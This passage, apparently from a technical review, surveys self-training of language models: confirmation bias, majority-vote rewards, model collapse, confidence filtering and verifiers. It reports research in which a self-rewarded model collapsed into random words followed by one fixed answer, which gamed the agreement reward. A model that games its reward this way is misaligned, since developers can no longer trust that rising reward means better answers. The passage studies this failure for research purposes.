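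Another approach is to pair human-written instructions with model-written answers. Nguyen and colleagues took instructions from several datasets, discarded the answers, and had Llama 2 Chat answer them all. Models trained on answers to real users' questions did better than models trained on answers to backtranslated instructions, even when the researchers limited the users' questions to about the same average length. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) also found human instructions better than machine-written ones when models supply the answers. This approach corresponds to forward translation and has the same risk that the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

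## Confirmation bias in language models trained on their own answers

A method is forward self-training if a model writes the answers and a student learns to reproduce them, no matter who wrote the questions. The best-known early example is *Self-Instruct*, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Starting from 175 human-written tasks, they had GPT-3 write new instructions and answer them. They discarded instructions that closely resembled earlier ones and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining examples, roughly 82,000 in all. On a test of unseen tasks, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers rose by 33 points out of 100. But only 58% of the 200 examples the researchers checked had a correct and acceptable output.

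GPT-3 probably gained from such poor labels because, as a base model, it rarely attempted the task it was given, and even flawed answers could teach it to do so. A model that already answers questions has little left to learn about attempting tasks from further rounds of training on its own answers, so confirmation bias should be easier to see in such a model.

### Five rounds on the same questions

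Sumit and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple training loop that used no filtering or added human labels. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and was then trained on its own short answers. The researchers tested each version on 600 multiple-choice exam questions outside the training set and measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option.

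At the start, the model's average confidence was 96.3%, but it got only 57.3% of the questions right. Anything that lowered its confidence would therefore look like an improvement, so the researchers rescaled its scores to match confidence to accuracy and applied the same rescaling after the fifth round.

| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 57.3% | 56.7% |
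| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, after rescaling | about 0 | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The first two rows hardly changed, but the 120 questions on which the model was most confident included 16 mistakes before training and 24 after it. Anyone who acted only on the model's most confident answers would therefore encounter 50% more mistakes. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss this increase and conclude that the loop was harmless.

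This is milder than what Arazo and colleagues found in image networks, where pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good when there were few human labels. The language model had learned its facts in pretraining, and 3,000 short answers a round were probably too few to change them.

### Where the extra confidence came from

Training a model on exact samples from its own predictions does not shift those predictions on average, so something else in the training loop had to cause the shift. Sumit and colleagues found two ordinary design choices that did.

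One source of confirmation bias was truncated sampling. As is common, the model chose each word from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If the likeliest word has a probability of 96%, it is the only member of that set, so the model always picks it, and training on the model's answers pushes the word's probability towards 100%. The set had only one member for 73% of the words in the first round and 90% by the end, because fewer candidates are needed to reach 95% as the model becomes more confident.

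The other was training on each answer twice. For example, if a model has a 70% probability of answering A and 30% of answering B, and the sampled answer is A, the first pass raises the probability of A to 76% with the step size used earlier. A fresh sample would now be B 24% of the time, and training on those B answers would, on average, offset the push toward A. The second pass instead trains on the same A again, which raises its probability to 80%.

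The researchers measured how much of the model's entropy, its uncertainty while writing answers, survived each round.

| How the model trained | Entropy kept per round | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer twice, truncated sampling | 79.5% | 3 |
| Each answer twice, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Half of the answers twice, truncated sampling | 88.1% | 3 |
| Each answer once, truncated sampling | 94.4% | 3 |
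| Each answer once, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of training steps, so the gain from fitting each answer once doesn't come only from training less. With both changes, entropy was 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later, consistent with the zero-gradient argument. But this was a single run, and the model's confidence on the exam questions ended 7.3 points too low, so steady uncertainty in written answers doesn't guarantee the right confidence on another kind of question.

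Much of the excess confidence can be removed without labels. In each round, Sumit and colleagues rescaled the model's scores until its average uncertainty on unlabelled questions matched that of the rescaled starting model. In all but one variant of the loop, this brought calibration error within one percentage point of the error after rescaling with labels. The method also worked with a model of 8 billion weights. However, rescaling does not correct the new mistakes among the answers the model is most confident in.

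The study is a preprint with small models. The researchers tested 19 versions of the loop on the smaller model, running eight of them three times each and the other 11 only once. They trained the model on short written answers but measured its confidence from the letters of multiple-choice options, which may behave differently from confidence in a paragraph. They set out to show that calibration degrades before accuracy, but found this in only one of three runs. They distinguished the overall level of confidence from how well it ranks answers only after seeing the data.

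### Rewarding the majority answer

Sumit and colleagues' loop had no method for separating good answers from bad. A popular method is to sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined this vote with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a higher reward than its other attempts. The model wrote 64 answers to each question and trained on 32 of them. Answers that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0.

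They trained on the questions of each test, without the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of their models answered correctly before and after this training. AIME is a competition mathematics exam, MATH-500 is a set of 500 school competition problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
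| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are far larger than those in science, where the specialised mathematics model got slightly worse. They also exceed what majority voting alone could produce. On another competition test, a small model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Training on one test also improved scores on the others.

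Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for some reason other than weak mathematics, and its answers to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, those answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, so the model may have learned largely to stop and state its answer.

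### How wrong votes can still help

On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and gets 10 of 64 votes, the right answer gets 3, and the other 51 are scattered mistakes. Only the 10 votes for the most common answer earn a reward. The 51 mistakes correctly earn nothing, so about 80% of the rewards are accurate. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as a reason why the method tolerates wrong majority answers.

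The average accuracy of the rewards is at best a partial explanation of why training can tolerate wrong votes. In the example, every rewarded answer is wrong, so training on that question favours a mistake however accurate the rewards are on average. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They point out that all the questions in a batch change the same weights, and calculate that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. A wrong vote therefore matters only if the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

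Let *B* be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong vote. Let ρ<sub>g</sub> measure how well the updates from correct labels align with one another (the average cosine between pairs), and ρ<sub>e</sub> how well the errors do. If single errors are about as large as single correct updates, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update is

$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\;\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}}$$

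Wilson and colleagues measured ρ<sub>g</sub> at about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. With 30% wrong votes and unrelated errors, *R* is 0.21 for 256 questions and 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors align as well as the correct updates do, *R* is about 0.3 even with 10,000 questions, and a larger batch won't reduce it.

They then corrupted correct labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates with those from the original labels. A value of 1 means the expected updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can take the estimate slightly above 1.

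| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 10% reversed at random | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 20% reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, 10% reversed according to the answer's length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Correct labels, 20% reversed according to the answer's length | 20.4% | 0.29 |

With 30% reversed by length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one, so the damage depends on whether the errors follow a rule. The requirement resembles the independence that co-training needs, except that the errors have to differ from question to question rather than between two judges.

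The wrong majorities in their experiments met the requirement. They estimated that training on the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong vote. But correct labels worked better over a whole run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. These figures come from 20 training steps on one model, and the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would if they were unrelated.

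### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded the majority answer in much the same way, but they trained for longer on large sets of problems and compared the result with training on the true answers. At first the two methods performed about equally well. On the hardest set, of 17,398 competition problems, the self-trained model's performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, before it had gone through the set once. Then its accuracy on other tests fell sharply while its reward jumped.

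When the researchers read the outputs, they found essentially random words followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behavior earns a high reward. If 60% of a model's answers to a typical question agree, it earns about 0.6. A model that answers "4" to everything earns 1 on every question, because its answers always match the majority vote.

The model did not collapse in this way when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the same 30 AIME 2024 questions that Zuo and colleagues had used. It settled on one answer for each question, after which every attempt earned the same reward and it had nothing left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new questions makes a universal answer worth learning. This may be why the two studies, which used the same 7-billion-weight model, give such different impressions of the method.

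They found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- Stop early. A labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to find the peak.
- Take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. The result was about as good as with updated votes and more stable.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how often the sampled answers agreed. After three passes the model had not collapsed and had roughly matched training on the true answers to the whole set.

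Using fixed votes is in some tension with Wilson and colleagues' measurements, in which votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but produced much less of the correct update. One study measured the direction of a single step and the other the stability of a long run, so the better choice may depend on how long the developer trains.

Other researchers have seen the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a steadier reward, reports that majority voting deteriorated sharply on all three Qwen models tested on one mathematics set. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority votes improved only models with extra pretraining in mathematics. An ordinary Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed towards a single output after 500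 steps. A small Llama model benefited only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Extra mathematical pretraining increased that benefit, but did not help when the model was fine-tuned on final solutions alone.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Take again the model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and a popular misconception 40%, and suppose its other mistakes are scattered. The vote picks the misconception over the right answer about two times in three with 16 samples, five times in six with 64, and almost always with 1,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this bias from the chance variation in a small vote. The chance variation can be estimated from the votes themselves,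 and they reduce its effect by making cautious updates on questions where the vote is unstable. The bias generally cannot be detected without outside supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that refining the vote reduces confirmation bias but leaves the reward tied to the model's own answers.

### One set of votes, two results

Factors other than the quality of the votes also matter. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) trained a small model to fill in details of online shop products from images and text, such as the type of lock on a suitcase. After fine-tuning on 120 listings labelled by a larger OpenAI model, the small model got 75.1% of the test details right.

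Kulkarni then had it answer questions about 5,000 unlabelled listings seven times each, kept the cases where more than half of the answers agreed, and trained it to write the majority answers. Using 1,000 listings raised accuracy to 78.5%, but accuracy declined almost steadily as the number grew, and using the full set lowered it to 66.5%. Kulkarni suggests that a small model produces seven very similar answers, so training concentrates its probability on the same few words and strengthens its early mistakes, but he didn't test this.

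The alternative was to train on pairs, each with one answer that matched the majority and one that didn't. He used direct preference optimisation, which widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers relative to the model's starting point. With the same voting procedure, accuracy reached 85.7%, and it rose with every increase in the number of listings. One likely reason for the difference is that the pairs include the losing answers, so the model learns what to avoid. Questions on which all seven answers agreed also drop out because they have no losing answer, and the model has the least to learn from them. The study covers one model and one task, and gives no range of results over repeated runs.

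### Trusting the student over the teacher

A model's own predictions cause the problem in all of these experiments, but they were part of the solution in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. The paper studies what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises, as people may be with future AI. To simulate this, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels.

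The large model often did better than its teacher, but it also learned some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss that gives weight to the student's own opinion:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

where *f* is the student's prediction, *f<sub>w</sub>* is the weak teacher's label, and *f̂* is the student's current prediction turned into a definite yes or no. Suppose that the student gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 20%. Without the extra term, training pulls the student down to 20%. If α is 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, and the student keeps its answer.

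The extra loss term is a form of Lee's pseudo-label, and it also pushes the model towards certainty. It helped here because the student was more capable than the teacher. Pretraining had prepared the large model well for the tasks, and it would not have made many of the teacher's mistakes. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, this loss brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Burns and colleagues reported that none of their methods worked consistently in every setting, and the student remained well short of its potential at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

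Charikar and colleagues (2024) later worked out how much a student can gain in a simplified case, in which the models predict numbers and the penalty is the squared error:

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between student and teacher}$$

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.20 and the trained student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.05 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that can reproduce all of its teacher's mistakes will do so, and the bound then equals the teacher's own error. The result assumes, among other things, that the student's range of possible predictions includes the truth. It agrees with Goel and colleagues' finding that a student gained more from a weaker teacher when the two were less alike. In ordinary self-training, the teacher and student start as the same model, so a confidence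 loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, would only reinforce the teacher's.

### Confirmation bias and model collapse

Shafayat and colleagues call their model's failure "model collapse", but that term usually refers to a different effect, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described. Shumailov's group fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on text that the first one wrote, and repeated this several times. The models lost the rarer parts of the original text first and later degenerated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

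Collapse requires only a finite sample and repetition, with no push towards the model's favourite answers. Suppose that 1% of the answers in a collection are of a rare kind, and a model that simply copies the observed proportions learns from 100 samples. The chance that none of the 100 is of the rare kind is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, and a model that never saw the rare kind will never write it. If each model's 100 outputs train the next, 99 in 100 such sequences of models eventually lose the rare kind for good, and in the remaining one it is the only kind left, so its average share across sequences stays at 1%. Confirmation bias requires a push, such as truncated sampling or a reward for agreement, and can cause damage within a single round.

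The remedies differ accordingly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many collapse experiments throw away the old data in every round, and compared this with keeping the real data and adding each new batch of synthetic data to it. In a simple linear model, they proved that the error after *n* rounds of replacement is *n* times the original error, while with accumulation it is at most

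$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the original. After ten rounds, that is 10 times against 1.55. Language models that they trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting worse with replacement and staying about as good with accumulation.

However, real data does not keep a model calibrated. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, the model's accuracy stayed at 56.9% and the fifth of answers it was most confident in were 88.1% correct, but its average confidence ended 19 points too low. Rescaling without labels removed most of that error.

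## Confidence filtering in language model self-alignment

Image classification methods such as FixMatch limited confirmation bias by training only on pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold. This rule was not universal, since He and colleagues' translation system did about as well when it kept every machine translation. Developers of self-aligned language models also adopted the rule, but they needed a different score because a written answer has no obvious equivalent of a class probability.

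### Three measures of confidence

An image classifier divides a probability of 100% among a fixed set of classes, so 95% for one class leaves 5% for the others. A language model can also compute the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but the result depends mostly on length. An answer of 100 words, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of 0.6%. The same answer in slightly different words has its own probability.

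Turning the question into a choice between two words restores something like a class probability. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model receives a question *q* with its own proposed answer *a* and has to say whether the answer is correct. The score comes from the probabilities of the next word:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid q, a)}{P(\text{True} \mid q, a) + P(\text{False} \mid q, a)}$$

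If the model gives "True" a probability of 60% and "False" 15%, the score is 60/75, or 80%.

Li and colleagues also used a prompt to get Humpback's 1-to-5 ratings, but a 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability that the pair is good. The scale rewards helpfulness and an assistant's tone, so a fluent but false response can get a 5.

The third score is the share of sampled answers that agree. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues (2022), is the usual reference for it in self-training. Their model wrote many worked solutions to each question, took the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, and trained on the solutions that reached it. If 48 of 64 solutions end in the same number, the confidence is 75%. This works for sums and multiple-choice questions, but two essays almost never match word for word, so agreement is of little use for open-ended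 writing unless another model judges which essays are equivalent.

Agreement among a model's samples can also guide it without any training. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) collected short instructions for single reasoning steps from problems on which the samples agreed, and used them to guide the model on problems where the samples disagreed. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, GPT-4.1-mini solved 48.7% by itself, 59.7% by majority vote and 66.4% with the stored instructions. Because its weights stayed fixed, the model could not become more confident by training on its own answers.

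All three scores can rank answers without labels, but none can show how often the answers above a given score are right. Suppose a model is 100% confident in every answer. Its calibration error is zero if all the answers are right and 100 points if all are wrong. A judge who sees only questions and answers can't tell these cases apart, so any single estimate is off by at least 50 points in one of them. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a bound of this size for any judge without true labels, however capable.

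The bound describes the worst case, and ordinary models do better. On 14,042 exam questions, the confidence of three models tracked their accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence was a poorer guide to the gap between confidence and accuracy, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.53, two of them not significant. (The paper describes these as near zero, which is a stretch.)

Self-training can raise a model's confidence without making its answers more accurate, which is a reason to keep a fixed share of the answers, such as the most confident tenth, instead of everything above a fixed threshold. If self-training doubles the raw score behind each yes-or-no judgement, an answer that had a confidence of 85% now has 97%. It passes a 95% threshold although it is no more likely to be right, while its rank among the answers stays the same.

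Confidence can grow in this way even without training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer exam questions, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. They report that calibration error rose steadily over the rounds. Most of their experiments changed only the prompt, and the fine-tuned versions learned from an outside dataset, so the results are evidence about self-criticism, not about training on filtered answers. Recalibration helped, but according to the abstract it worked best in every round, and according to the introduction it worked best once at the end.

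The label-free recalibration that Sumit and colleagues used doesn't contradict the bound, because they had calibrated the starting model with labels.

### What Humpback's filter let through

The filter was essential to Humpback, which gained nothing from unselected web pairs at any size of training set. A cut-off of 4 kept 195,043 of the 502,133 candidates (39%), and a cut-off of 4.5 kept 41,821 (8%). With either, the win rate rose as Li and colleagues added more pairs. They fitted the relation

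$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where *w* is the win rate and *N* the number of training examples. The slope α was 6.95 for Humpback's data and 4.43 for the human-written conversations of Open Assistant, so doubling the data added about 1.6 times as much to the win rate.

To test the filter directly, one of the researchers labelled 250 candidate pairs as high or low quality and rated 20% as high. The researchers compared the pairs selected by the first model, trained only on seed data, with those selected by the second, which had also trained on the first model's selections. They report each model's precision (the share of selected pairs that were high quality) and recall (the share of high-quality pairs that were selected).

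| Selector | Precision | Recall | Pairs picked | Good pairs picked (of 50) | Poor pairs picked (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.44 | 0.09 | about 10 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |
| Second model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 52 | 46 | 6 |

The second model's filter was better than random selection, though it looks poor by the standards of image classification, since it missed more than half of the good pairs and nearly half of its picks were bad. Counts calculated from the percentages show that a random choice of 42 pairs would have contained about 8 good ones, while the second model's 42 picks contained 22. It accepted 44% of the good pairs and 10% of the poor ones, which raised the odds that a pair was good by a factor of 4.4, from 1:4 to slightly better than even. GPT-4's filter raised them by a factor of about 31.

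Low recall matters little when there are half a million candidates. A selector that finds only one in every eleven good pairs can still collect thousands, whereas a person with 250 expensive examples could not discard so many. This is one reason filtering suits language models better than it suited older methods, whose unlabelled collections were often small or covered few classes.

The second model was better mainly because it accepted more pairs. It accepted good pairs about five times as often as the first model, but also poor pairs more than three times as often. The rise in precision from 0.44 to 0.52 could easily be chance, because the first figure is based on only about ten accepted pairs and has a standard error of about 16 points.

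The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on 100 examples chosen by each selector. The win rates were 35.7% for the first model's picks, 37.7% for the second's and 41.0% for GPT-4's, each with a standard error of about 3 points. They conclude that better selectors produce better training data. The win rates are in the expected order, but even the difference between the first model and GPT-4 is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

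If the second model had the same precision on the whole collection, some 20,000 of the 41,821 selected pairs would be poor. This estimate is loose because the model selected 17% of the test pairs but only 8% of the collection, so the test pairs were probably not typical. Still, Humpback improved even though a large part of the selected data was probably below the researchers' own standard. The poor pairs that passed the filter were presumably close to acceptable, such as a useful passage in the wrong tone, while the filter removed web page fragments that answered nothing.

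He and colleagues may have succeeded without a filter because all their machine translations were at least attempts at the right task. They also trained on real pairs last, whereas Li and colleagues mixed real and synthetic pairs.

### Errors that pass every check

Repeating a self-check catches more slips, but it doesn't catch errors that the model consistently marks as correct. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes an unusually strict three-stage filter. The first stage has the model infer the question from the answer and compares the result with the real question. The second checks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and the third checks whether the answer is complete and solves the problem. Each stage runs *v* times, and an answer must pass every run.

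Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 answers, 70 are right, 20 contain slips and 10 contain misconceptions. Each run of the factual check passes right answers and answers with misconceptions 98% of the time, and answers with slips 50% of the time.

| Runs of each stage | Right answers kept | Slips kept | Misconceptions kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
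| 1 | 66 | 10 | 9 | 78% |
| 5 | 52 | 0.5 | 7 | 87% |

More runs can raise the share to at most 87.5% (70 out of 80), because the model rejects misconceptions no more often than right answers. Beyond about five runs, the filter mostly discards good answers. The ceiling would be higher with a second judge whose errors were independent of the writer's.

Filters also discard a particular kind of correct answer, the unusual or complex one. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) studies programs that a model writes and then checks with its own tests. Correct programs of this kind can fail those tests and be discarded. Human annotators found substantial gaps and mistakes in such tests. Adding more tests of the same simple kind helped less and less, and sometimes made results worse. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which filtering by model-written tests brought no improvement.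 Richer tests, applied less rigidly, kept more of the unconventional programs.

A fixed threshold similarly favours the classes that an image network learns fastest. When Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on its own handwritten digits in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, they kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit, because a single ranking would have favoured the digits that were easiest to draw. Their filter still disproportionately rejected the harder styles within a digit. A developer who keeps the top tenth of a mixed set of answers could likewise rank poems, programs and medical advice separately.

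### Theories of repeated filtering

Recent theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether filtering makes repeated self-training safe. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially over rounds unless there is enough real data. They also prove that a model can avoid this by filtering its outputs with its own confidence scores, even if all the later training data is synthetic. As Sumit and colleagues describe the setting, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the base model, which stays fixed throughout the loop, scores them.

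Yi and colleagues study a verifier from outside the loop, which may be a person or a better model. Their task is linear regression, which means estimating the coefficients θ* that connect inputs to an output. The verifier has a rough idea of the answer, a ball of possible coefficients with centre θ<sub>c</sub>, and it accepts a synthetic example only if the example is close to what θ<sub>c</sub> would predict. Let *D<sub>k</sub>* be the average squared distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's centre after *k* rounds. They prove that

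$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model converges on the verifier's centre, even if that centre differs from the truth. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but on the same point.

Suppose the true coefficient is 2.0, the verifier's centre is 2.2, and each round closes 30% of the remaining distance to it. A model that starts at 1.70 moves to 1.85, 1.96, 2.03 and 2.08. Its error falls from 0.30 to 0.03 in three rounds, then climbs towards 0.20. A developer who stopped at the third round would report a large improvement. If the model had started at 1.90, its error would have risen from 0.10 towards 0.20.

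How strict the filter should be in a single round depends on how good the model already is. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) sets the filter's tolerance relative to the model's initial error, which is on the order of √(*d*/*n*) for *d* coefficients and *n* real examples. A tolerance far above that error would reject almost nothing, so the model would learn little.

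Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion, that selecting synthetic data can cause collapse. They consider hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records and so judge synthetic data by its similarity to their own narrow sample. In their model, a loop draws examples from a normal distribution, keeps the share nearest to a target, adds them to all the earlier data and fits a new distribution. They prove that its mean moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero. Without selection, accumulating the data would have prevented the collapse.

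A one-dimensional case with the target at the centre shows why. The middle half of a bell curve has only 14% of the curve's variance. If the selected examples replaced the old data, the variance would fall to 14%, 2% and 0.3% of the original over three rounds. When they join it, round *t* adds one narrow batch to *t* earlier ones, so

$$v_t = v_{t-1}\left(1 - \frac{0.86}{t+1}\right)$$

and the variance falls to 57%, then 41%, reaching 14% after ten rounds. It goes on shrinking roughly as *t* to the power −0.86. Accumulation slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

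The proofs are compatible, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

| | What selects the data | What the result measures | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The model's own confidence | Growth of error | Error stays bounded |
| Yi and colleagues | An outside verifier, perhaps biased | Distance from the true coefficients | The model adopts the verifier's view |
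| Qiao and colleagues | Closeness to one target | Variety of the data | Variety disappears |

All three descriptions could apply to the same loop, which would have stable errors, converge on a slightly wrong result and produce increasingly uniform output. If the scorer is the base model, as in the first row, the second row suggests that the loop would converge on the answers the base model already scores highest, which would prevent collapse but wouldn't make the answers true.

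The third result depends on the filter keeping the same share of examples in every round, however uniform they have become. A filter with a fixed acceptance range would cause less and less shrinkage once most examples fell inside it. Humpback avoids the compounding because its second round scored the same pool of human-written passages again, so a narrower model could not pass its own narrow writing to the next. A loop that trains on the top tenth of its own answers lacks this protection.

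### Which experiments test self-filtering

The experiments give good support to filtering by a verifier with outside information. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tests this on an arithmetic task, predicting the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). A network trained on 200,000 examples generated 10 million more, and a new network trained on all of these did worse than the first. In simulations with verifiers ranging from random selection to perfect judgement, the results improved consistently as the verifier did.

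Yi and colleagues trained their digit generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images more closely match real ones. The generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the generator deteriorated badly. But the best verifier they used as a filter had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop partly passed on what the verifier had learned. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains that levelled off early or reversed.

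In their language test, a model with 135 million weights summarised news articles for 15 rounds. After each round they kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The scores rose and then levelled off, while those of an unfiltered model stayed near their starting point. This filter required a human summary of every article, so it is closer to supervised selection than to self-curation.

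Sumit and colleagues tested a model that filtered its answers by its own confidence. Training on the half of each round's answers it was most confident in left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident, though this was a single run. Their filter compared answers to different questions, whereas the proof by Fu and colleagues concerns several answers to the same question. Keeping the most confident answers across questions favours easy questions, from which the model has little to learn.

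### A verifier with labels of its own

If the scorer needs information that the writer lacks, a small number of human labels may be enough to supply it. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, used them to train a separate verifier:

1. A model with half a billion weights wrote worked solutions to 200 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The researchers marked each solution true or false by comparing its final answer with the known one.
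3. They trained a copy of the same base model to predict these marks.
4. The first model solved 100,000 problems without known answers, and the verifier judged the solutions.
5. They kept 2,911 solutions, those that the verifier judged correct with the least uncertainty, and trained the first model on these and the original 200.

Accuracy was 25.2% before training, 26.6% after training on the 200 labelled problems, 30.1% after adding the filtered solutions, and 30.6% after training on 3,000 labelled problems instead. The verifier started from the same weights as the writer, so the new information came from the labels. It was trained on the writer's own mistakes, training that a general-purpose grader usually lacks. Since the writer's accuracy was about 25%, the verifier had roughly 150 mistakes and 50 correct solutions to learn from.

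The evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. With 500 test problems, the 3.5-point gain over training on the 200 labels alone is about 1.2 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. The researchers also used the answers to another 500 problems, more than the 200 they trained on, to decide when to stop training. Oliver and colleagues had criticised the same practice in image classification.

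A developer can also use the human labels to measure the bias of the pseudo-labels and subtract it. Suppose a reward model has to learn how often people prefer the longer of two answers. A language model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 70%. On 100 pairs that people have also labelled, the language model picks the longer answer in 68% and people pick it in 56%. The language model therefore overstates the preference by about 12 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 12, or 58%.

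Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to the gradient at each training step, and let the correction be partial:

$$\hat g = (1-a-b)\,g^{\,n,f} + a\,g^{\,n} + b\,g^{\,N,f}$$

Here *g<sup>n</sup>* is the gradient from *n* human-labelled examples, *g<sup>n,f</sup>* is the gradient from the language model's labels on the same examples, and *g<sup>N,f</sup>* is the gradient from its labels on *N* others. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the formula uses only the language model's labels on the larger set and gives 70% in the example. With both set to 1, it makes the full correction and gives 58%. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, it gives 64%.

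A partial correction can be better because the correction is itself uncertain. With only 100 human labels, 12 points might really be 5 or 20. If *B* is the size of the language model's bias and *S* is the part of the variation in the human-labelled gradient that the language model's labels can't predict, the best setting when *N* is very large is

$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

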